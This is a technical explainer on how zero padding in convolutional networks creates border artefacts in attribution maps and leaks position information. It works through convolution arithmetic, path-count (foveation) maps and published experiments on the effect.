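# Zero padding and image-border artefacts in convolutional network attributions

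## Convolution, padding and importance maps

Convolutional neural networks are image models that slide small grids of learned weights across a picture. To find out why a network gave a particular answer, people often draw an attribution map, an image-shaped array that scores how much each location contributed to the output. Some of these maps have a rim that nothing in the picture obviously explains. A photograph of a dog in the middle of a lawn, for example, might produce a map with a bright band along the top edge or a dark frame all the way round. The network may really be using the edge of the picture, or the rim could come from the zeros that most convolutional networks add around the image at layer after layer, or from the arithmetic of the attribution method. Nobody can tell which from the map alone. Most of the direct experiments on this date from 2019 to 2023, but the kind of padding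 they examined is still the usual one.

### What a convolutional layer computes

A convolution places a small grid of weights, the kernel, over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds the products. It then moves the kernel and repeats the calculation. For a one-dimensional input x and a kernel f of width 2k + 1, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, write the output at position t as the sum of f[j] · x[t − j], with j running from −k to k. The minus sign means that the kernel is flipped. PyTorch's standard convolutional layer, *Conv2d*, omits this flip, which makes no difference when the weights are learned in training.

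A colour image has three channels, so a 3 by 3 filter in the first layer has 27 weights. It also has a bias, one more learned number that the layer adds to every sum. The grid of results is a feature map, and a unit is one filter together with its feature map. A layer with 64 units produces 64 feature maps. The network usually applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, before the maps become the input channels of the next layer. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. A stride of 2 makes the map about half as wide and half as high.

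The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input that can affect it. One 3 by 3 layer gives a field 3 pixels wide, a second widens it to 5 and a third to 7. Strides make it grow much faster. Kayhan and van Gemert note that the field in modern networks is typically several times the size of the image, so in a deep layer even the activation at the centre can have the image border inside its receptive field.

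A layer is translation equivariant if moving an object in the input moves the feature map by the same amount. It is translation invariant if the output does not change when the object moves. Many classifiers end in global average pooling to make their output invariant. This replaces each final feature map with its mean, which does not depend on where in the map the activity was. In theory, the object's position then has no effect on the output, but this assumes that the layers are exactly equivariant and that the image has no edges. Strides already make the equivariance only approximate, because a map with cells two pixels apart cannot shift by half a cell when the object moves by one pixel.

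### What happens at the edge

When a 3 by 3 kernel is centred on a corner pixel, five of its nine weights fall outside the image. Valid convolution avoids this by computing outputs only where the whole kernel fits. Same convolution pads the input just enough that the output keeps its size, and full convolution pads it enough that every weight passes over every pixel. For an input of width n and a kernel of width 2k + 1, the output widths are n − 2k, n and n + 2k respectively. A 5 by 5 input under a 3 by 3 kernel thus gives a 3 by 3, 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 map. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) uses the name half padding for same convolution.

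Valid convolution trims the image at every layer, so the losses add up in a deep network. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that ten layers of 5 by 5 kernels reduce a 240 by 240 image to 200 by 200, removing about 30% of its area, all from the border. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, add that constant sizes let designers combine feature maps from different layers, as residual networks do. Full convolution enlarges the maps at every layer. Same convolution, which keeps their size constant, is therefore the usual choice, but it requires deciding what values to put in the margin.

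The table shows the common answers for the row 3 5 8. Its third column gives the outputs of a kernel of three ones, which adds three adjacent values.

| Padding | One value added at each end | Sums of three neighbours | Two values added at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 3 5 8 0 | 8, 16, 13 | 0 0 3 5 8 0 0 |
| Reflect | 5 3 5 8 5 | 13, 16, 18 | 8 5 3 5 8 5 3 |
| Symmetric | 3 3 5 8 8 | 11, 16, 21 | 5 3 3 5 8 8 5 |
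| Replicate | 3 3 5 8 8 | 11, 16, 21 | 3 3 3 5 8 8 8 |
| Circular | 8 3 5 8 3 | 16, 16, 16 | 5 8 3 5 8 3 5 |

The middle sum is 16 whatever the padding, while the right-hand sum ranges from 13 to 21. Reflect and symmetric are both forms of reflection padding, which fills the margin with mirrored values, but reflect leaves out the edge pixel and symmetric repeats it. NumPy offers both. PyTorch's convolutional layers offer zeros, reflect, replicate and circular, but not symmetric. This omission rarely matters, because replicate gives the same result as symmetric when the padding is one pixel wide, which is all that an ordinary 3 by 3 layer needs. Circular padding joins the right edge to the left and the bottom to the top, which suits a panorama but can put sky next to grass in an ordinary photograph.

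PyTorch fills padding with zeros by default. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) describes zero padding as by far the most popular choice and attributes this to better benchmark scores when the training and test data come from the same source. Alsallakh and colleagues also credit it with training and inference up to 50% faster than some alternatives. *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (January 2026), a paper on simulating materials, still calls it the most common strategy, but picks a padding to suit each side of its own data. It wraps left to right, repeats the bottom row because the metal continues unchanged below, and uses zeros only at the top, where the simulated quantities are close to zero. Zero padding has no such justification for a photograph, because the scene outside the frame is not zero, nor is it a mirror image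 of the inside.

In the first layer, zero padding usually surrounds the image with grey rather than black. The pretrained image models that PyTorch distributes take colour channels scaled from 0 to 1, minus a mean (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and divided by a standard deviation of about 0.22 or 0.23. Zero then represents the average colour of ImageNet, the large photograph collection used to train most of these models. This colour is a slightly warm grey, while black is roughly −2.1, −2.0 and −1.8 in the three channels. In deeper layers, zero is the lowest value a feature map can hold after a ReLU. A unit with a positive bias may stay above zero even on a blank patch of the image, so the padding can differ from the features that a blank patch produces.

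### Maps of importance

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) sorts thirteen current attribution methods into four families. One family needs the attention matrices of transformer models, so it does not apply to convolutional networks. Gradient methods, one of the other three families, measure how much the score for a class would change if a pixel changed slightly. The simplest gradient method, the saliency map, takes the absolute value of the score's derivative with respect to each pixel. Integrated gradients adds up the derivatives along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.

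Class activation maps start from the last feature maps instead. Grad-CAM, the best-known version, weights each map by its average gradient, adds the maps together and discards negative values. It then enlarges the resulting coarse grid to the size of the image. Occlusion, a perturbation method, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older approach, starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, by fixed rules, until it reaches the pixels.

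Ablation applies occlusion inside the network. The experimenter replaces a unit's activation with zero or another fixed value and measures the change in the output. Ablating the whole feature map gives one number for the unit, while ablating one location at a time gives a map of the unit's effect, which takes 49 runs for a 7 by 7 feature map. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, ran a regional version on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. For 100 correctly classified images, they switched off activations in random order, either on the object or on the background, and the object activations had the larger effect on the network's decision margin. Setting a location to zero gives the next layer the same value as zero padding, so zeroing the edge of a feature map in effect widens the padding for that unit.

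### Four sources of border importance

The architecture itself can use border pixels less than interior ones. In Alsallakh and colleagues' count for a 3 by 3 kernel, a pixel well inside the image enters nine sums. A corner pixel enters one under valid convolution, four under same convolution with zero padding, and nine under full convolution. The shortfall under valid and same convolution compounds from layer to layer. It exists before any training, whatever the image contains, and would leave a dim rim on an importance map even if all the network's weights were equal. The rim reflects a real property of the model but carries no information about what the model has learned or about the image.

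The attribution method can also distort the border, and this is the only source of border artefacts that is a fault of the map. Kim and colleagues, for instance, had to blank the outermost gradients in their own method because unusually large activations along the padding drew the attribution away from relevant features. Such a fault can be hard to distinguish from a fact about the model, as another of their experiments shows. They replaced a 10 by 10 pixel square in the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random noise. A network trained on these images reached 73.1% test accuracy, against 74.6% for one trained on the originals, and its saliency maps were still nonzero over the noisy corner. Kim and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be untruthful, which seems a little strong. The noise held no information about the class, but it may well have affected the score,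 since their own explanation for noisy maps is that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. A gradient measures this sensitivity, so the map would then describe the network correctly and mislead only a reader who took it as a guide to useful evidence.

A third possibility is that the network has learned to use position. Position is informative in photographs because, as Kayhan and van Gemert point out, the sky tends to be at the top and a sofa near the bottom. Convolution with global pooling was supposed to prevent networks from using position, but padding gives them a fixed reference point. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) identified zero padding as the key source of position information. Border importance of this kind reflects how the model works, even if it is often unwelcome, and removing it from the analysis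 can be a mistake. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) describes a group of artificial neurons, in a network that models brain activity, that responded strongly to every stimulus. Padding artefacts at the edges of the feature maps were the cause, and the group vanished when the researchers sampled only the central regions. They kept the edges in their main analysis because they considered the artefacts part of the network's normal operation.

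Finally, the border pixels may hold real evidence, such as an animal half out of the frame or a strip of sea along the bottom that helps to identify a boat. The map is then correct, and the rim reflects both the model and the picture. In ImageNet photographs, however, content more often makes the rim darker. Alsallakh and colleagues remark that the target objects mostly lie away from the periphery, so content alone should produce a somewhat dark rim.

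Moving the image content roughly separates these cases. Importance caused by unequal use of pixels, distortion by the method or learned position stays at the border when the content moves or is replaced, while importance caused by real evidence moves with the content. Some importance depends on both content and position. For example, if a network treats blue as sky only near the top of an image, a blue patch may lose its importance when it moves to the middle.

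### The border ratio

Visual estimates of how much attribution lies near an image's border are unreliable, partly because the border region takes up more area than it seems to. The border ratio is a simple, non-standard correction that divides an outer ring's share of the total absolute attribution by its share of the image area. Absolute values keep positive and negative scores from cancelling. A ratio of 1 means that the ring has exactly the attribution its size would predict.

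In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, a ring 16 pixels wide contains 13,312 of the 50,176 pixels, or 26.5%, and leaves an inner square of 192 by 192. If 40% of the attribution falls in the ring, the ratio of its share of attribution to its share of area is 0.40 / 0.265 = 1.51. In a class activation map of 7 by 7 cells, the outermost ring of cells contains 24 of the 49 cells, so the same 40% gives a ratio of 0.82, which means less attribution per cell than average. If this map is enlarged to 224 by 224, each cell becomes a block 32 pixels across, and a 16-pixel ring is only half as wide as a block. For coarse maps, the ring should therefore consist of whole cells and be measured before enlargement. The largest possible ratio is 3.77 for the 16-pixel ring and 2.04 for the ring of cells, so a comparison between two methods is fair only at the same resolution and ring width.

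A bright top edge and a dark bottom edge can average out to a ratio near 1, so it helps to compute the four sides separately too. A ratio of 1.51 on one photograph may just mean that the dog was standing at the edge. An average over many images is more informative, especially when compared with the ratio that the same network and method give on blank or shuffled images. Even then, the ratio measures the size of the rim but doesn't identify its cause.

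The first tests for the cause examine the border pattern that the architecture produces without learned weights, and how the attribution method itself behaves at an edge. The next tests are trying to decode position from the features, changing the padding, and shifting and cropping the image. The last test is ablating units that respond to the border.

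## How zero padding tells a network where the border is

A row of seven ones contains no features, so any variation along it after a convolution must come from its two ends. The table shows such a row passing through three layers. Each layer pads the row with one value at each end and applies the kernel (1, 1, 1).

| Stage | Zero padding | Reflection padding |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
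| Layer 1 | 2 3 3 3 3 3 2 | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 |
| Layer 2 | 5 8 9 9 9 8 5 | 9 9 9 9 9 9 9 |
| Layer 3 | 13 22 26 27 26 22 13 | 27 27 27 27 27 27 27 |

With zero padding, each end value in layer 1 is the sum of two ones and a zero, so it is 2 instead of 3. In layer 2, the outermost value is 0 + 2 + 3 = 5, and the next one in is 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, which is also too low even though the kernel did not touch the padding there. After layer 3, the values from the border inwards are 13, 22, 26 and then 27 throughout the middle, so each of the three outermost positions has its own value. The effect moves inwards by one pixel per layer. A kernel 2k + 1 wide would move it by k pixels, and after a stride of 2 each of those pixels covers two pixels of the original image.

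The contrast also grows with depth. The middle value is 1.5 times the end value after one layer, 1.8 times after two and about 2.1 times after three. With more layers of this kind, the row approaches the shape of half a sine wave, with a ratio of about 2.6. *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks* (2020) describes a more extreme case in very wide linear networks, whose training depends only on a fixed measure of similarity between images. Under zero padding, a single pixel comes to dominate this measure as depth increases, while under circular padding depth makes no difference.

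Reflection, replicate and circular padding add only more ones here, so every sum in a layer is the same.

In a real picture the brightness varies, so a single value is ambiguous. A row of twos gives 26 44 52 54 52 44 26 after three layers, so a 26 could come from the end of a bright row or from near the middle of a dimmer one. A second unit that passes the original brightness through unchanged removes the ambiguity. If a later layer multiplies that brightness by 27 and subtracts the three-layer sum, the result is zero in the middle at any brightness and positive everywhere else.

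*Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2019), an early paper to describe the effect, reports that it requires a receptive field large enough to reach the border and padding values that differ clearly from the layer's inputs. The paper's larger model seemed to have learned that the handwritten digits in its training images were always centred. Circular padding helped prevent this even when the receptive field grew, but the paper tested it on only one dataset.

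### Blank images and biases

Zero padding can mark the border even in an image made entirely of zeros, provided the layers have biases. Such an image seems to fail the second condition because it matches the padding, and without biases every layer does output only zeros. With a bias of 1 in each layer, the first layer turns seven zeros into seven ones. The second layer pads those with zeros and produces 3 4 4 4 4 4 3, and the effect then spreads inwards as before.

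Alsallakh and colleagues observed this sequence in a trained traffic-light detector. They gave it a zero-valued image and averaged the feature maps in each layer. The first layer's average was flat, and the second layer's had a rim one pixel wide. The rim thickened in later layers, and by the eighth it had become a set of lines spreading inwards. Similar lines appeared when they averaged the detector's feature maps over real road scenes, so the lines were not peculiar to the zero-valued image.

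*An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tests the biases more directly, with a billiards simulation. A network predicts how three balls will move, using only the parts of the feature map inside the balls' bounding boxes. Zhu and colleagues replaced the features of the video frames with meaningless values, so the network could follow a ball only if its feature map differed from place to place. The table gives the error of its short-term predictions (squared distance times 1,000).

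| Input | Biases | Zero | Reflect | Replicate | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video frames | Yes | 2.72 | 2.74 | 2.82 | 2.73 |
| All zeros | Yes | 2.97 | 144.34 | 144.35 | 144.42 |
| All zeros | No | 144.41 | 144.43 | 144.31 | 144.42 |
| All ones | No | 3.36 | 144.37 | 144.43 | 144.43 |
| Fixed random values | Yes | 2.91 | 3.01 | 3.04 | 3.17 |

These results match the arithmetic. With zero padding, the network does almost as well without a picture as with one, unless the input is all zeros and the network has no biases. The other paddings fail on every constant input. They work with fixed random values because the network can use an unchanging pattern as a map of positions. Errors were just as low when the random values changed at every training step, which is harder to explain. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features only have to differ between boxes, but this leaves open how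 the network could learn to use differences that never repeat.

Zero padding provides position relative to the image frame, which may not be the position that matters. When Zhu and colleagues added walls at a varying distance from the frame, the error was 2.04 with an all-zero input and 1.13 with the actual pictures. When they also divided the table with a bar in a random place, the errors were 3.68 and 0.91.

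### Telling left from right

The kernel (1, 1, 1) gives the same values at both ends of the row, so its output indicates the distance to the border but not which border it is. An asymmetric kernel can also indicate the side. Applied without flipping, the kernel (1, 0, −1) subtracts each pixel's right neighbour from its left one. On seven ones with zero padding it produces −1 0 0 0 0 0 1, and a ReLU leaves only the 1 at the right end. The mirror-image kernel, followed by a ReLU, responds only at the left end. Both kernels are ordinary edge detectors responding to the step between the ones and the padding zeros. Vertical versions distinguish the top border from the bottom one.

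At the left border, the left column of a kernel multiplies only zeros, so that column adds nothing to the output. In Alsallakh and colleagues' traffic-light detector, the first rim to appear was darker than the interior on the left side and brighter than it on the other three. They traced the difference between the sides to asymmetries in the kernels.

A layer's average feature map can have a similar rim on all four sides even when many of its units respond to only one side. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, averaged all the kernels in each layer of several image classifiers. The averages were mostly close to symmetric, although single kernels favour particular directions. The averages were less symmetric in a VGG-16 network with random weights, so the symmetry seems to come from training. The main exceptions were first layers and, in residual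 networks, layers with a stride of 2, where the padding often falls unevenly on opposite sides.

### Weights that never reach the edge

Kayhan and van Gemert give a formula for the unequal use of border pixels. It counts how often a one-dimensional convolution uses the pixel at position a:

C(a) = Σᵢ Σⱼ [i = a − j]

Here i runs over the positions at which the layer computes an output, j runs from −k to k, and the bracket is 1 when the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. If the image had no edges, the count would be 2k + 1 for every pixel, one for each weight in the kernel. For an image n pixels wide, the three kinds of convolution differ as follows.

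| Convolution | Output positions | C(a) near the left edge | C(a) near the right edge | Seven pixels, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | k + 1 to n − k | a, up to a = 2k | n − a + 1, from a = n − 2k | 1 2 3 3 3 2 1 |
| Same | 1 to n | a + k, up to a = k | n − a + k + 1, from a = n − k | 2 3 3 3 3 3 2 |
| Full | 1 − k to n + k | 2k + 1 | 2k + 1 | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 |

The count is 2k + 1 everywhere else. (Kayhan and van Gemert start the range for full convolution at −k, one position too early, but this does not change the counts.) The counts for same convolution equal the layer 1 outputs in the seven-ones example, where each output is the sum of the real pixels under the kernel. Extending the count through many layers gives a map of path counts.

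A low count matters because the same weights are never applied to a given edge pixel. Under same convolution with a kernel of three, the leftmost pixel is multiplied by the middle and left weights but never by the right weight, because the kernel's centre would have to lie outside the image. The kernel (0, 0, 1), which copies every pixel one place to the left, therefore deletes the leftmost pixel and keeps all the others. Valid convolution loses more, since it multiplies the leftmost pixel only by the left weight.

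Kayhan and van Gemert conclude that a network can use absolute position most readily with valid convolution, and can also use it with zero-padded same convolution, but not with full convolution. However, the output of full convolution still marks the border, even though the layer uses every pixel equally. For example, seven ones become 1 2 3 3 3 3 3 2 1. Full convolution is exactly equivariant only when an object moves over a background that stays at zero in every layer, and biases usually prevent that. This special case may be why Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks with Zero-Padding*, credit zero padding with *enabling* what they call translation-equivalence.

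Researchers also disagree about whether networks that use valid convolution, which adds no padding, have position information. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) measured accuracy at different grid locations on a canvas and found that networks without padding did much worse at the border than padded ones. It interprets this as evidence that the unpadded networks had no position information there, which appears to contradict Kayhan and van Gemert. A simpler possible explanation is that valid convolution uses edge pixels less often, so a network may lose accuracy there because it receives less of the picture, whether or not it can infer position.

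### Why pooling does not remove the cue

The deleted pixel explains how a convolutional network can classify images by where a patch appears. Kayhan and van Gemert placed an identical patch in the top-left corner of some images and in the bottom-right corner of others, then trained a network to tell the two groups apart. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5 by 5 kernel and zero padding, followed by a ReLU and global max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in the feature map. It classified the images perfectly, although max pooling discards the location of that value.

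A one-dimensional version shows how this can work. The kernel (0, 0, 1) turns the row 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 into seven zeros, because it pushes the only active pixel out of the frame. It turns 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 into 0 0 0 0 0 1 0. The maximums are therefore 0 and 1. The pooling layer ignores position, but the convolution has already turned the difference in position into a difference in strength. Average pooling would also give different outputs, 0 and 1/7. Full convolution would keep the pixel in both cases and give a maximum of 1 each time.

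For a whole patch, a suitable 5 by 5 kernel would have a positive weight in its bottom-right cell and large negative weights in the others. It responds only when that cell overlaps the top-left pixel of the patch, so the kernel's centre is two pixels above and two pixels to the left of that pixel. The layer computes an output at that point if the patch is in the bottom-right corner of the image, but if the patch is in the top-left corner, the point lies outside the frame and the feature map stays at zero. Unlike in the seven-ones example, this works even if the zeros in the margin match the background, because the two positions differ in whether the layer computes that output.

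Padding can affect a fair amount of what even a shallow network pools. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) trained a network with two 3 by 3 layers and global average pooling on the 32 by 32 pixel images of CIFAR-10. Padding can affect the outer two rings of the network's final feature maps, or 240 of the 1,024 positions that are averaged. When the researchers shifted 100 test images by one pixel in each of eight directions, the predicted class stayed the same in 85% of the tests. They attribute the changes in prediction to padding and stride, but both layers have a stride of 1, so stride cannot be responsible. Padding may not explain all of the changes either, because a shift also pushes a row or column of the picture out of the frame.

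### How far inwards the cue reaches

Kayhan and van Gemert then measured how far from the border a network can still use position. They shrank 3,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set to 56 by 56 pixels and divided them equally among training, validation and test sets. They made two images from each photograph, placing it in the top-left corner of a black square of 112 by 112 pixels in one and the bottom-right corner in the other. The network again had to tell the corners apart. To make the task harder, they added a black border of 0, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 pixels on all four sides. With a 128-pixel border, the image is 368 pixels wide, and the photograph lies 128 pixels from its two nearest sides and 184 from the other two.

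They compared BagNet-33, a residual network with its receptive field restricted to 33 by 33 pixels, with ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which have much larger receptive fields. They tested each network with random frozen weights, with frozen weights pretrained on ImageNet, and with weights trained from scratch on the task. All of them could classify position to some extent. Networks with random weights did so only fairly close to the border, pretrained networks did so further in, and networks trained from scratch did so furthest in. BagNet-33 failed at large distances, as expected if the receptive field limits how far the cue can spread.

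ResNet-18 could still classify position 128 pixels from the border. No pixel in an ordinary 224 by 224 ImageNet input is more than 112 pixels from the nearest edge, so the cue could in principle cover the whole image. Kayhan and van Gemert do not say which of the three kinds of weights this figure refers to, and the difference matters. Training from scratch optimises the network to find position, so it shows what the architecture allows. The frozen pretrained weights are closer to normal use, because the convolutions had learned only to recognise objects. The black surroundings also make the task easy, because nothing between the photograph and the frame obscures the cue. Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on classifiers from 2025 or 2026.

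Recent theory helps to distinguish what a network could do with the border from what it does. Most of this theory concerns diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from a random pattern step by step. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) derive the best denoiser for a network that sees only a patch around each pixel and treats all positions alike. This denoiser compares the noisy patch with every patch in the training images and moves the pixel towards a weighted average of the central pixels of those patches. Each training patch has a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise and d is the distance between the noisy patch and a suitably dimmed copy of the training patch.

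Zero padding reduces the number of training patches that can match a given patch. Noise practically never produces a value of exactly zero, so a patch with a row of exact zeros must come from the edge of an image. The denoiser then compares it only with training patches at the same distance from that edge. It compares a patch that includes a corner only with training patches from exactly the same location. Patches that contain no padding can still match any training patch from the interior.

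Kamb and Ganguli tested whether this border-aware denoiser or one in which every pixel has access to its exact location better predicted the images that trained networks produced. Their small residual network has a receptive field of 17 by 17 pixels, so the central 16 by 16 pixels of a 32 by 32 image cannot receive any signal from the border in a single step. The border-aware denoiser predicted this network's images better on all four datasets. Their other network was a U-Net, which shrinks the image and enlarges it again, so its receptive field covers the whole image. For the U-Net, the exact-location denoiser did better on CelebA, a collection of faces in similar positions, with a median r² of 0.90 against 0.85. The border-aware denoiser did better on CIFAR-10, with 0.90 against 0.87.

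From this, Kamb and Ganguli conclude that the U-Net seemed to use position far from the border only on CelebA. Their evidence is weak for handwritten digits and clothing, where the versions gave almost the same results (0.89 and 0.88 on digits, 0.93 each on clothing). Still, the contrast between CelebA and CIFAR-10 helps limit what can be concluded from the distance experiment. A receptive field that reaches the border makes position available, but whether the network uses it seems to depend on how much position helps with the training data.

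Larger models also rely on the border. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model, the attention layers receive no information about position. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for its source in the convolutions in *Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation*. They divided the feature maps into regions with strips of zero padding. Regions with padding along the top tended to become sky, and those with padding along the bottom tended to become sea or land. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, twice the width it was trained for, the model repeated objects and muddled the layout. Adding zero padding around a central 512 by 512 square restored the layout there but left a visible seam. Zhou and colleagues infer that the position cue weakens when it has farther to travel to the centre, and their readout tests support this.

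Other theoretical work treats the border as an exception to a uniform rule. Kang and Farias Sales Rocha Neto (2025), in *Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors*, prove that convolution is a special case of selecting nearest neighbours, but they need zero padding to extend the result beyond interior positions. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) assumes a field with no special positions. Zero padding, strides and normalisation keep its small U-Net from being exactly equivariant, so the paper presents its measurements on trained models as diagnostics rather than proofs.

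Training can also partly undo the effect. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) compared paddings in a network that sharpens low-resolution images. Zeros were an exceptionally poor estimate of the missing values beyond the edge, but the trained network's error near the edge was about as large as with better estimates. Its overall error was slightly higher, which is consistent with the network using some of its capacity to correct for the zeros. A strong border pattern in the middle layers therefore does not necessarily reach the output.

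The main consequence for attribution maps is that border effects extend beyond the edge. The last feature maps of a typical ImageNet classifier are 7 by 7 cells. At this size, padding can alter 24 of the 49 cells after one 3 by 3 layer, 40 after two, and all but the centre cell after three. Removing the outermost cells of a Grad-CAM map would therefore leave 25 cells, most of which the padding may have altered. Attribution methods score only real pixels or cells, not the padding. If a classifier relies on an object's distance from the frame, some of that reliance may therefore appear as a higher or lower score on the object itself, well away from any edge.

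## Working out the border pattern that the architecture alone produces

The sizes of a network's layers determine part of the border pattern on its importance maps, so anyone who knows those sizes can calculate that part without labelled data and before looking at a map. Only departures from the calculated pattern need another explanation.

### Counting paths

The path count of an input pixel is the number of routes through the convolutions from that pixel to the output. A pixel enters several sums in the first layer, each result enters several sums in the second, and each distinct chain of sums is one route. For a single layer, the path count equals Kayhan and van Gemert's C(a). Researchers call a map of these counts a foveation map, after the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision.

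To count the routes without tracing each one, Alsallakh and colleagues set every weight to 1, add up the values in the last convolutional layer and take the gradient of this sum with respect to each input pixel. In a network without nonlinear steps, each route from a pixel adds the product of the weights along it to that pixel's gradient. Every product here is 1, so the gradient is the number of routes. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had earlier done the same calculation for a single output at the centre, to find which part of its receptive field has the most influence.

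In a real network, a sum over each window has to replace max pooling, which passes the gradient only to the window's largest value. Normalisation layers should be off. ReLUs can stay if the input is positive, because every later value is then positive too. In VGG-19, a classifier with 16 layers of 3 by 3 kernels, a pixel far from the border has 9¹⁶ routes to the output, or about 1.9 quadrillion, even with one channel per layer. Counting all the network's channels makes the number too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but a single channel gives the same pattern in a plain chain of layers like this one.

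The table gives the counts for a row of seven pixels and a kernel of three.

| Padding | One layer | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 2 3 3 3 2 1 | 1 3 6 7 6 3 1 |
| Zero | 2 3 3 3 3 3 2 | 13 22 26 27 26 22 13 |
| Reflect | 2 4 3 3 3 4 2 | 17 33 30 29 30 33 17 |
| Symmetric | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 27 27 27 27 27 27 27 |
| Circular | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 27 27 27 27 27 27 27 |

Under zero padding, three layers give the same numbers as the seven-ones example, because a kernel of ones adds up the same neighbours in both directions. The edge pixel has 48% as many routes as the centre pixel, compared with 14% without padding. In two dimensions the row and column counts multiply, so a corner pixel has 169 of a possible 729 routes (23%) under zero padding and 1 of 49 (2%) without it.

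Reflect padding mirrors the second pixel into the margin, so the second pixel gains a path to the output that the edge pixel loses. Over three layers, the excess spreads inwards, giving a dim edge with a brighter band just inside it. Alsallakh and colleagues also saw this band in VGG-19.

Symmetric padding gives every pixel the same path count but does not apply the kernel weights equally to every pixel. In one layer, the leftmost pixel is multiplied by the kernel's left weight twice, the middle weight once and the right weight never. *Convolution Can Incur Foveation Effects*, an interactive web page by Yuan, Alsallakh and colleagues, shows which weights are applied to each pixel under each kind of padding. Of the methods in the table, only circular padding applies every kernel weight to edge pixels. A flat path count therefore rules out a shortage of paths at the border, but the network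 may still process the border differently.

### How wide the rim is in real networks

Alsallakh and colleagues drew these maps for VGG-19 with a 512 by 512 pixel input. Without padding, low counts covered large parts of the image. Zero padding confined them to a moderate rim, and full, symmetric and circular padding gave flat maps. The unpadded map is consistent with the results in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, where unpadded networks had poor accuracy near the border and the shortfall shrank towards the centre.

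A follow-up gives a formula for the rim's width. Alsallakh, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?*, define it as the distance from the border to the nearest pixel with the maximum count:

E = Σᵢ (dᵢkᵢ − pᵢ − sᵢ − dᵢ + 1) · (s₁ · s₂ · … · sᵢ₋₁)

For layer i, k is the kernel width, p the padding, s the stride and d the dilation, which is the spacing between the kernel's weights (1 in an ordinary layer). A zero-padded 3 by 3 layer with a stride of 1 widens the rim by one pixel times the product of the strides before it. VGG-19 has 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4 such layers in its five stages, and the strides before them multiply to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The rim is therefore 2 + 4 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 118 pixels wide. Without padding, each layer adds twice as much, so the rim is 236 pixels wide. A dilation of 2 also doubles the width, even with enough padding to keep the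 maps the same size.

For ResNet-50, Alsallakh and colleagues calculate a width of 180 pixels. (The formula gives 182; their worked example omits a small contribution from the first layer.) The widths for both networks exceed the 112 pixels from edge to centre of a 224 by 224 image, so neither network has any pixel with the full count at that size. The expected pattern therefore slopes across the whole image, most steeply near the edges, and cropping a narrow frame would not remove it. The width in pixels does not depend on image size, so smaller images lose proportionally more.

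Strides can add a fine grid to the pattern. A kernel of width three with a stride of 2 and one zero at each end uses the pixels of a seven-pixel row 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1 times, because neighbouring kernel positions overlap on every second pixel. The counts are uneven whenever the kernel width is not divisible by the stride. VGG-19 avoids this by pooling over 2 by 2 windows with a stride of 2, but when Alsallakh and colleagues widened those windows to 3 by 3, a checkerboard appeared in the path counts. Standard ResNets have such a checkerboard too, so a regular grid in one of their gradient maps may be unrelated to the picture.

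### When the padding is uneven

A stride of 2 can also make the pattern lopsided. If the row has six pixels instead of seven, the kernel fits in three positions. The first covers the left-hand zero and pixels 1 and 2, the second covers pixels 2 to 4, and the third covers pixels 4 to 6. No position covers the right-hand zero, and the counts become 1 2 1 2 1 1.

Alsallakh and colleagues give the condition for using the padding evenly on both sides:

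h_in = s(h_out − 1) + k − 2p

Here h_in and h_out are the heights of a layer's input and output, and the same condition applies to the widths. The right-hand side is the input height that the kernel's positions cover exactly. For a 3 by 3 kernel with stride 2 and one pixel of padding, an input of 224 gives an output of 112, but 112 outputs need only 223 input rows. The kernel never reaches the zeros at the bottom and right, so the layer uses zeros only at the top and left. An input of 225 gives 113 outputs, which need exactly 225 rows.

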